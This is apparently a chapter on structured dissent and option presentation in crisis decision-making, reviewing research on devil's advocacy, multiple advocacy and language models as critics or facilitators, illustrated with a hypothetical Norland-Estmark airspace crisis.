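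The usual remedy is structured dissent, meaning any procedure that requires someone to argue against the favoured course. Psychologists have tested it mainly with small groups solving business problems, and political scientists have studied it in American administrations. More recently, several teams have used a language model as the dissenter.

### Three procedures

Devil's advocacy takes its name from an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587, whose holder argued against each candidate for sainthood. In a meeting it works like this:

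1. The group settles on a plan.
2. An assigned critic attacks the plan's assumptions, evidence and forecasts without offering another plan.
3. The group answers the criticism, then revises the plan or drops it.
4. The critic attacks the new version, and so on until the group is ready to commit itself.

Norland's critic might ask how destroying a battery would free two prisoners, or what the president would order if Estmark fired back.

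Dialectical inquiry asks for more work:

1. The group writes down its plan and the assumptions behind it.
2. A second group reverses those assumptions and builds the plan that would suit them.
3. The two groups debate both plans.
4. Everyone agrees on which assumptions survived and builds a final plan on those.

The strike assumes that Estmark's leaders ordered the shot, that pressure will make them release the airmen, and that they will not retaliate. The opposite assumptions are that a local commander fired without orders, that the leaders want a way out, and that they would have to answer an attack. A plan for that situation would start with a private comparison of radar tracks and an offer on flight routes. Cosier, a management scholar, sees this second plan as the fundamental difference between the two methods and suggests that criticism alone may bring the same benefits.

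Multiple advocacy is a way of running a government rather than a single meeting. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposes that a leader use the disagreements that already exist among officials. A neutral process manager makes sure that someone speaks for each serious option, helps the weaker advocates, and corrects faults in the process before they affect the leader's choice. In Norland, the manager would notice the foreign minister's doubts, give the ministry time and intelligence reports to develop them into a case, and schedule the minister to speak before the defence minister.

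### Results from small groups

Most of the experiments gave groups a business case and had judges rate their plans. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and plain consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Both methods of structured dissent led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision, which matters if the ministers who make a decision must also carry it out.

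Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offered an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups that used either form of dissent did significantly better than their average member had done alone, while consensus groups did not. The members apparently knew things that an agreeable discussion did not bring out. Schwenk (1990) pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not.

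It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. The result most relevant to the range of options comes from Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995). Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or only received an expert's advice. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. In a management game described in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry left players better placed for the long term and more satisfied. With so few groups in each study, the ranking could easily depend on the task. The evidence for organised disagreement is much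 firmer than the evidence for choosing one method over the other.

More disagreement is not always better, though. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of differing views fades quickly as conflict grows more intense.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that someone playing devil's advocate could have the same effect as someone who really disagreed. She describes her two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Everyone started with a low figure. The experimenters scripted the messages so each participant saw either three people who agreed with them or two who agreed and one who wanted a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere,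 while others believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

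Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the group knows the critic's real view. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe the assigned argument. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than those in the other three conditions, which did not differ from one another, so the benefit disappeared even when a known believer was asked to play the role.

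These results are consistent with the business experiments, which compared an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a real one. An assigned critic may well improve a plan and still do less than a colleague who actually disagrees. Nemeth's evidence comes from one research group and concerns thoughts and solutions rather than final decisions, but the matched scripts make the comparison unusually well controlled.

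The practical lesson is to look for real disagreement before assigning someone to dissent. The Catholic Church abolished its devil's advocate in 1983 but later invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It rejected his case. In Norland, the foreign minister's actual doubts are probably worth more than a critical speech assigned to the transport minister.

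### George's nine malfunctions

George studied American decisions about whether to make commitments, intervene or escalate, and identified nine ways in which the process had gone wrong:

- The leader and the advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond.
- Advisers disagree, but their disagreement does not cover the full range of options.
- Nobody speaks for an unpopular option.
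- Advisers settle their differences in private and bring the leader a unanimous recommendation.
- Advisers agree among themselves that the leader must face a hard decision, but none of them will raise it.
- The leader depends on a single channel of information.
- Only a plan's supporters have examined its main assumptions.
- The leader hears an objection but does not ask anyone qualified to look into it.
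- The leader is impressed by a consensus without asking how firm it is or how the advisers reached it.

Some cases in George's notes show how common these faults are. According to one account he cites, only the Army really wanted to keep biological weapons, but the question did not reach the president for years because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons after his staff ordered a formal study that required the departments to set out alternatives. Such a requirement can bring forward an option that no official is willing to recommend.

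Debate does not make up for missing facts. In 1954, when President Dwight Eisenhower considered intervening in Indochina, his advisers argued unusually hard, but George concluded that none of them had adequate analysis to support their position. The Army's detailed study seems to have arrived after the president had decided.

George would have the president's national security adviser manage the process, provided the adviser did not also recommend policies, defend them in public, guard the president's personal political interests or carry out decisions. A manager with a favourite option has a reason to give the others less time. George cites the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, when McGeorge Bundy was supposed to protect the president's options. According to one account, hostile to Bundy, he favoured intervening.

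I. M. Destler of the Brookings Institution criticised the proposal in the same journal that year. His main complaint in *Multiple Advocacy* (Destler, 1972) was that George defined the manager's role carefully but hardly explained where its holder would get the power to play it. Cabinet members have departments, budgets and allies in Congress, while a manager without opinions has only the president's confidence. Destler thought George's own model for the role, Eisenhower's assistant Robert Cutler, had far less influence than the job required. He also quoted Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen on a drawback of open argument: a president who chooses between pieces of advice also chooses between advisers, and may hesitate to overrule a proud cabinet officer in front of others.

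Thirty years later, George and Eric Stern's *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviewed the research and found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped governments discover and avoid errors. But governments had applied the system so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate as a whole. George and Stern thought devil's advocacy helped somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in making it work. Their favourable assessment of multiple advocacy rests on case studies, and George had invented the system.

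George expected the stress and lack of time in a crisis to strain multiple advocacy just when leaders most needed a balanced debate. Norland has six hours, so the president would have to appoint the manager and settle the rules before any aircraft was shot down.

### Dissent as a ritual

A government can include a dissenter in its deliberations and still ignore his arguments. George Ball, the under secretary of state, repeatedly argued against escalating the Vietnam War, and President Lyndon Johnson's circle came to treat him as its devil's advocate. In 1968, James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, called this the "domestication" of dissenters. Ball could feel that he had fought for his view, and his colleagues that they had heard the other side, but the policy did not change.

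Everybody knew that Ball believed what he said, which put him in much the same position as the accomplice in Nemeth's experiment who was assigned a view they already held. That accomplice's arguments lost their effect once they belonged to a role. The parallel is only suggestive, because Johnson may not have been open to persuasion by anyone. Thomson claimed that the advisers converged on bombing although the president had asked for all the options. But other sources in George's notes suggest that Johnson had made it clear he would not lose South Vietnam, and no procedure can do much for an option that the leader has already excluded.

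Dissenters who refused the role could lose their place in the inner circle. Johnson shut out Vice President Humphrey after he opposed the bombing. According to Townsend Hoopes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, Humphrey returned only when he decided to "get back on the team".

Offering options can become a ritual too. Several observers of the National Security Council complained that officials added "straw man" options, written to be rejected, so that the favourite seemed to have been chosen from real alternatives. Counting the families of options would not detect this, because a straw man from a missing family raises the count.

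After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, its military intelligence service set up a small, permanent devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. It is unclear from the surprise alone whether the unit shared the mistaken view or warned against it without effect, and a designer would need to know because the remedies differ. A unit that shares the common view needs other people or other information, while one that warns without effect needs someone with authority who has to answer it. To ensure such an answer, Norland could require the minister who favours an option to reply in writing to the main objection, and put both texts on the president's page.

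### A language model as the critic

A machine critic has no career to protect, so colleagues cannot punish it for disagreeing. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the idea, using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In the study, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a recommendation from a separate prediction program, which the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data so that it did badly on Black defendants with few earlier offences.

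The critic had four versions. It attacked either the majority's first opinion or the program's recommendation, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. When it took part throughout, it replied to a message only if it judged that the writer was analysing the case and held the view the critic was attacking.

Groups with a critic made more accurate predictions than groups without one in only one of the four conditions, where the critic attacked the program's recommendation and took part throughout. The gain was small, at 0.135 standard deviations, and with four styles compared, a gain with a p-value of 0.047 could easily be luck. The critics that attacked the majority had no clear effect, though one of those conditions had only 17 groups. People who worked with the most useful critic rated their own performance and teamwork lowest of all, so a government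 that chose the critic its ministers liked best would probably have rejected it.

The experiment suggests using a second AI system to question the first. Chiang and colleagues had found earlier that groups follow a machine's recommendation too readily, even more than individuals do. In Norland, one model could draft and assess the options, and a model from a different developer could look for faults in the assessments.

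### When the AI speaks for a junior member

Hierarchy gives people a reason to keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), researchers in South Korea, tried to reproduce this pressure in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would supposedly decide whether the junior earned a bonus, and the instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a bold one. Each group discussed one task by itself and another with an AI that raised a counterargument, usually as a question, about every eight messages.

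Satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale with the AI, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, or how safe people feel voicing disagreement, did not change significantly. One junior said the AI showed that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found it useful at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on.

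The team then added a private channel in *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a study of 96 people in 24 groups. Some juniors could use it to send their points to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them among its own counterarguments so that seniors could not tell which were which. The juniors felt worse, although the design was meant to protect them.

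| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI raises counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Interviews suggest why. The juniors expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. A junior who argues openly and loses has at least made the seniors respond to a person. Across all conditions, the groups chose what the seniors preferred 80 per cent of the time.

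Each AI condition had only 12 juniors. The two studies also seem to overlap. Juniors who heard AI counterarguments have the same average for psychological safety in both, 4.08, with the same spread, so the larger study probably includes the smaller one's groups. The studies are better read as one body of evidence than as separate confirmation of the same finding. They also measured how people felt, and the tasks had no right answer to check the decisions against.

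### A language model as the facilitator

A facilitator manages the discussion without taking sides, much like George's process manager. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of an AI in this role, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sports event. The researchers split the facts among the members so that everyone's notes favoured one city, while the combined notes favoured another. To find the best city, a group had to pool its facts and weigh them fairly.

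Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds. The AI facilitator often addressed silent members by name. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts, out of 30, than groups without help, an effect of 0.61 standard deviations. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61 per cent of groups with the AI facilitator and 39 per cent of groups without help.

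The AI did not improve the groups' decisions. Groups with the AI chose the best city 23 per cent of the time and groups without help 31 per cent, a difference that could be chance. If the groups with the AI had added up the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen correctly. Instead, they gave too much weight to facts about the city they had preferred from the start. Groups with human facilitators did no better, but the facilitators were untrained participants, so this result is weak evidence about professionals.

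A longer list of options may not change a leader's choice by itself. Norland's ministers could hear every argument for mediation and still judge mediation by how it compared with a strike they already liked.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied other effects of a facilitator in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. The first experiment compared three models as facilitators. The second compared a facilitator that summarised, one that looked for faults in the discussion and asked questions, and no facilitator.

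The AI did not bring the groups significantly closer to agreement, perhaps because most of them nearly agreed anyway. Participants still preferred having it, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the gap in message counts between talkative and quiet members stayed about the same, and people wrote slightly less when the AI was present.

The AI also changed how groups divided money among charities. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than in groups without a facilitator. Neither facilitator had instructions to favour any charity. Judging by the transcripts, the AI seems to have given individual members' proposals, including unusual ones, more standing by repeating and tidying them up. Parisi and colleagues treat this part of their results as exploratory, and did not design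 the experiment to test it. Participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI had shifted the result.

An AI adviser's summaries need as much checking as its recommendations. If it tells Norland's ministers that "the discussion seems to be moving towards a limited strike", it may push them towards one.

### Criticism or a counter-plan

The experiments do not settle whether a critic should also propose a plan, but the purpose of a crisis adviser favors it. Criticism alone can leave Norland's president with a weakened case for a strike and no alternative, and people who must act within hours may then return to the strike. *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates*, a trade article in Chief Learning Officer, similarly advises critics to help a team develop several strong options instead of simply opposing one, though it does not test this advice.

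A counter-plan takes more time, but software reduces this because Norland's staff can take one from the adversarial option generation they have already run. The meeting could begin with a short criticism of the favourite's two or three weakest assumptions, followed by the strongest option that does not depend on them. Ministers would then have to answer the criticism as well as choose between the plans. A mild favourite should get the same treatment, with a firmer counter-plan.

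### How often the AI should object

People stop listening to a critic that objects to everything, as the senior did. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, some participants who preferred no facilitator said that their group already agreed and that the AI disrupted the flow. The AI could instead speak only when agreement comes suspiciously fast. Nemeth gives a reason for this in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that one challenger frees others to speak even when the challenger is wrong.

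"Too fast" is hard to define. Parisi and colleagues' questioning facilitator had a rule of this kind, which applied when people agreed early or gave no reasons. The rule was so loose that it fired almost constantly, 636 times in 225 five-minute conversations, or an average of nearly three times in each.

For Norland, a fixed challenge would be more dependable. The AI would speak once, ten minutes before the president decides, whatever the mood of the room, so nobody could resent it as a comment on their behaviour. It would speak a second time only if the ministers were about to choose something they could not undo and had discussed fewer than three families of options. Staff can check both conditions from the meeting record without judging anyone's tone. Short, scheduled objections may still turn into a ritual, as Ball's did, so the written reply from the option's sponsor would matter as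 much as the objection.

### Whether people should know it is a machine

Lee's team hid which messages came from a person, though it did not hide the AI's presence. Hiding the source would cause more harm in a cabinet than it did in the laboratory, because a president needs to know whether an objection comes from a minister who has read the intelligence or from a program that generates objections on request. Concealment would probably fail anyway, since seven ministers know one another's views and could easily guess which of them doubts the strike.

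If a minister is afraid to speak, a human process manager can help more than the AI can, by raising the minister's doubt with the president privately and naming the minister only if the minister agrees. The AI should present only its own views and label them as its own.

Labelling has a drawback, since people may discount a machine's dissent, and they have some reason to if the machine was told to disagree. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer genuinely opposing views, but a model told to "challenge the majority" resembles Nemeth's assigned critic more than her sincere one. A possible middle way is for staff to ask several models, in many runs, which course they would recommend and why, before any minister states a preference. If some of the models reach a different conclusion from the ministers, they will have done so without being told to object. Staff could then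 present that conclusion as a minority view, with the reasons and without treating the number of runs as a vote. None of these experiments tested whether people find this kind of machine dissent more worth answering.

### Dissenter or process manager

An AI that drafted the options should not manage the debate about them. George's rule against combining the manager's and adviser's jobs applies to software for the same reason it applies to people, and the charity experiments suggest that an AI can influence a result even when it has not been given a preference. Destler's criticism also applies. A human manager has the standing to walk into the president's office and say that the foreign minister has not been heard, whereas an irritated official can close the program.

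The AI is better suited to dissenting than to summarising. Its errors do less damage when it dissents, because people expect an attack and will look for weak points in it, whereas they tend to accept a summary. An AI critic can also prepare objections to all five options in a few minutes, so the favourite gets the same scrutiny as the others.

The process manager should be a person, but the AI can do some of the clerical work. It could use the record of the options to list which ones nobody has argued for, which assumptions only the sponsoring ministry has checked, and which claims rest on one source. Those are three of George's nine malfunctions. The AI should give this list to the manager privately, because a minister might have good reasons to stay silent in a crisis meeting. In Alsobay and colleagues' trial, the AI called on silent members in front of everyone, which worked, but the members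 were strangers using nicknames. The AI should also quote the proposals people made and leave the summarising to the manager.

### From online groups to a cabinet

Participants in the AI experiments were mostly strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes, for modest pay, about matters in which they had no stake. Ministers know each other, have the backing of their departments, and will have to live with the result. Some of these differences probably make dissent easier, since a minister with expertise is harder to silence than a stranger. Others make it harder, because a president can end a minister's career, while the bonus that a "senior" could withhold in Korea was only 5,000 won.

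The older experiments also tested some managers. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning, and both forms of dissent again led to better decisions than consensus. The management game of 1991 also included experienced managers. These results make it less likely that the benefit of organised disagreement is limited to students, though a business case still has no adversary who responds to the decision.

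How much weight a cabinet would give an AI is especially uncertain. The Korean seniors ignored their AI, while the experts whom Chivvis and Kavanagh gathered worried that a group would defer to the system. The AI's role may explain part of the difference, since the Korean one interrupted with questions and the other was a confident adviser that gave forecasts. If so, a group is less likely to defer to an AI critic than to an AI adviser, and more likely to ignore it.

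George noticed that an early experiment on conflict did not test groups in which a leader makes the decision. In it, 58 committees of three business students allocated investment funds by unanimity or majority, and sharp conflict could prevent agreement. In a government, the leader decides after hearing the argument, so George thought that groups with a leader might get the benefit of conflict with fewer drawbacks. The AI experiments also leave this untested, since they measured majority votes, shared decisions or averages. A president can choose without the ministers' agreement, so Norland can tolerate sharper disagreement than a jury or committee could.

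## Presenting options to a leader who has little time

After the search, the checks and the debate, Norland's president still has to choose from a page. Suppose the page opens with the strike on the battery, with a map and a timetable. Below it, under the heading "Alternatives considered", four other options get a line each. The page covers five families of options, but a hurried reader would see only the strike as a real one.

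Designers can avoid this, but they have to decide how many options to show, what order to show them in, whether to include a recommendation or probabilities, and whether people should write down their own ideas first. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from simpler tasks, such as identifying aircraft or treating injuries.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Air-defence crews have made both mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software had classified the jet as a missile. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What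 is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

The same researchers measured how often people make each mistake. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, ten rounds of aircraft identification. In each round, a cadet saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

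In the easier rounds, where a careful look gave the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Military training may explain the gap, but cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage.

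Both groups kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no clear difference.

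An AI adviser's good record can be dangerous in a crisis. An undergraduate thesis experiment put 113 people, most of them without relevant expertise, through five fictional nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They had under two minutes per crisis to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk rating that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. In the last crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI's report gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

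Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI. When the AI had made one glaring mistake earlier, 9.1 per cent launched. These percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44, so a few different decisions would change the result a good deal. No group had a human adviser, so people might trust a human adviser with a good record in the same way. The rating and the recommendation came together, so the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people.

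General beliefs about AI also affect how professionals act in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (2025), Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University tested security and emergency professionals in a simulated crisis. The VCU Wilder School reports almost 700 participants from the United States and Europe, although the article's abstract mentions only the United States. Whyte found that participants grew wary and less assertive when AI was shaping events, but not when it was absent or only helped human analysts. The small group who believed that AI could fully replace their profession did not show this restraint, and the university's account describes them as reckless.

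In that simulation the AI was part of the threat, which limits what the simulation can show about advice. Whyte's follow-up, *Bolts from the blue*, tests something closer to a crisis adviser. It used two simulations to compare no AI, AI as decision support and AI with authority to decide. According to the VCU Wilder School's summary, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI had authority, but behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis when it was an aid.

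### With or without a recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recommendations under time pressure in emergency medicine. In the study, 35 trauma clinicians listened to 12 simulated cases, each about a minute and a half long. They had until thirty seconds after each recording ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in three cases. In three others, a screen collected the key facts as they came in, and in the remaining six it also gave recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

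The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with facts and recommendations as with no support (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Facts alone produced no clear gain. But the difference between facts alone and facts with recommendations could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show which display is better.

The recommendations themselves probably did not produce the gain. Clinicians did about equally well whether the recommendation was right or wrong. They also gave many final answers before the recording ended, and so before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in cases where a recommendation was coming, compared with 55 or 56 per cent in the other cases. The recommendations cannot explain that difference, because nobody had seen them yet. Some clinicians said that a recommendation they disagreed with made them stop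 and think, which may help even when the advice is bad. In the 71 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared before they had moved on, clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice.

The clinicians resisted bad advice far better than the thesis participants did in the North Korean crises. The clinicians were experts, and most had formed a view from the facts before the advice arrived. The thesis participants were mostly amateurs, and their machine had just been right four times in a row. A president who knows little about radar but has seen the adviser do well in exercises may be more like the amateurs.

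Giving the recommendation first saves time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer. But the time saved is small compared with Norland's six hours, so the president's page can leave out the machine's recommendation. Ministers can recommend options in person, under their own names, after the president has read the page. If the president then asks for the machine's view, staff can present it together with the strongest objection to it.

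### Advice from several machines

Staff who use several models must decide whether to tell the president how many of the models agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this on 260 of the 348 people in their experiment. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 per cent of the time, and answered again.

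With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. Three advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs had a large effect on whether people changed their answers. When at least two of the three AIs were wrong about an income, participants who had initially been right kept their answer in 60 per cent of cases if one AI dissented, but in only 21 per cent if the AIs were unanimous. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Unanimity also helped people correct their own mistakes. With five advisers split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

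Language models share much of their training, so their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence in a crisis than in this experiment. If only one model disagrees, the page should include its reason. If the models split evenly, staff should find the fact they disagree about and include it.

### How many options, and in what order

Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of advisers, not the number of options. The usual limit of about five options comes from administrative practice, and arithmetic partly supports it. A president could read 24 options of 60 words each in about six minutes, but comparing them is harder, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five options and 276 for 24. Staff can keep the longer list ready in case the president asks for it.

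The other options on the page also affect how an option looks. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. People opposed to nuclear weapons also became more accepting of their use as the expected deaths of American troops rose. On Norland's page, listing a strike on ten air bases would make destroying one battery look moderate, and exaggerating the danger of doing nothing would have a similar effect.

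None of these experiments varied the order of options. But the trauma clinicians heard the facts in a fixed order, and in about half of the decisions they gave a first answer before hearing any examination findings. They changed only 11 per cent of their first answers. If presidents read the same way, whatever comes first on the page has a large advantage.

Ranking the options by any criterion favours somebody. The telephone call comes first if they are ranked from least to most forceful, and the strike comes first if they are ranked by how quickly they would damage Estmark. Drawing lots still gives one option the advantage of being first, since the president will read only one version of the page, but neither ministry can exploit that advantage.

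### Words or numbers

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs wrote that the CIA's plan to land exiles at Trinidad had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who had led their review, later said they had meant about 30 per cent, but civilian readers took the word as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, 2018) quotes an account in which Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

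Officials often defend vague wording by arguing that numbers look too precise and could bias decision-makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, particularly among the least accurate. Brief training may help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of nearly 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

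Numbers make readers more cautious, which helps a president who is about to strike by mistake but could harm one who needs to act at once. A language model can print "67 per cent" without calculating it, and the North Korean experiment suggests that readers may act on such a figure even when the evidence in front of them looks mild. Norland's figures should therefore come from trained analysts who put their names to them.

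### Writing a list before seeing the machine's

People who write their own ideas before seeing an AI's tend to produce more varied ones, as the experiments on metaphors found. It is less certain that writing first improves the final choice. Several experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review required people to give an answer before seeing the AI's. This made them less likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, so it reduces automation bias but increases algorithm aversion. Under time pressure, people may also stick with their first answer.

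Norland could avoid some of this by asking for a list of options instead of a choice, because someone who hasn't picked a favourite has less to defend. Like the planners, the president would write first, taking two minutes to note possible actions and the outcome it is most important to avoid. The president wouldn't rank anything, and would keep the note private until the ministers had spoken. If a serious option appeared only in the human lists, staff would check it the same way they check the machine's options.

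### Design rules and their support

None of these experiments had a leader choose from a page of crisis options, so even the better-supported rules go beyond what they tested. In the table, "good" means experiments on national security professionals tested something close to the rule. "Fair" means the experiments used other people or a rather different task, and "weak" means the rule is based on custom, reasoning or conflicting results.

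| Rule | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Give the probability of key facts in numbers | Survey experiments by Friedman and colleagues | Good |
| State how much testing the adviser has had | The cadets' response to such descriptions | Fair |
| Rehearse with the adviser, including a run in which it fails badly | The North Korean crises | Fair, but the groups were small |
| Present the adviser as an aid without authority | Whyte's simulations | Fair |
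| Show dissent among models | Tsuchiya and Baba's prediction tasks | Fair |
| Remove options that mainly make another look moderate | Surveys in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Fair |
| Have staff write their own list first | Experiments on creative tasks | Fair for variety, weak for the final choice |
| Leave out the machine's recommendation | Conflicting results from trauma care and the North Korean crises | Weak |
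| Show about five options and the current course | Administrative practice | Weak |
| Draw lots for the order | Reasoning only | Weak |

### One page for Norland

It is noon in Norland, and Estmark will charge the airmen at 18:00. The page begins with two lines about the facts most of the options depend on: "Analysts put the chance that Estmark mainly fears an attack at 40 per cent. Intercepted radio traffic, due by 13:30, could change this to 20 or 70." The options follow in an order staff drew by lot, with the current course at the bottom for comparison.

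| Option | Needs within the hour | How it could fail | What it closes off | Order by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly one escorted flight with an allied aircraft, outside Estmark's airspace | The ally's consent and a flight plan | Estmark fires again | The suspension of flights | 15:00 |
| Telephone Estmark's president and offer to compare radar tracks | A line to the president's office and data cleared for release | Estmark refuses the call, or the tracks show that Norland crossed the border | Very little, unless the tracks prove Norland wrong | 16:00 |
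| Destroy the battery that fired | A legal opinion and a target check; aircraft need four hours | Estmark retaliates and keeps the airmen | The call, the assurance and the suspension, perhaps for weeks | No fixed time, unless the battery moves |
| Suspend reconnaissance flights for 72 hours | An order and a public statement | Estmark calls it an admission of guilt and charges the airmen | The escorted flight, for three days | 17:00 |
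| Offer a written assurance about flight routes if Estmark frees the crew within two days | A text that lawyers and allies accept | Estmark publishes the offer and demands more | A strike, while the offer stands | 15:00 |
| Current course: fly as before and keep the present alert | Nothing | The airmen face trial | A settlement before the charges | – |

Every option gets about the same space, and none has a map or picture. Mediation and non-military pressure have no rows because no option of either kind could take effect in time. A line at the bottom of the page gives the number of options dropped. Delay has no row because the question of waiting appears in the last column for every option.

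The fourth column is the easiest to leave out, because drafters tend to consider options one at a time. It shows that the president cannot both suspend flights and send an escorted one, and that the telephone call rules out almost nothing. An official who wants to be seen to act could start with the call and keep the option to strike.
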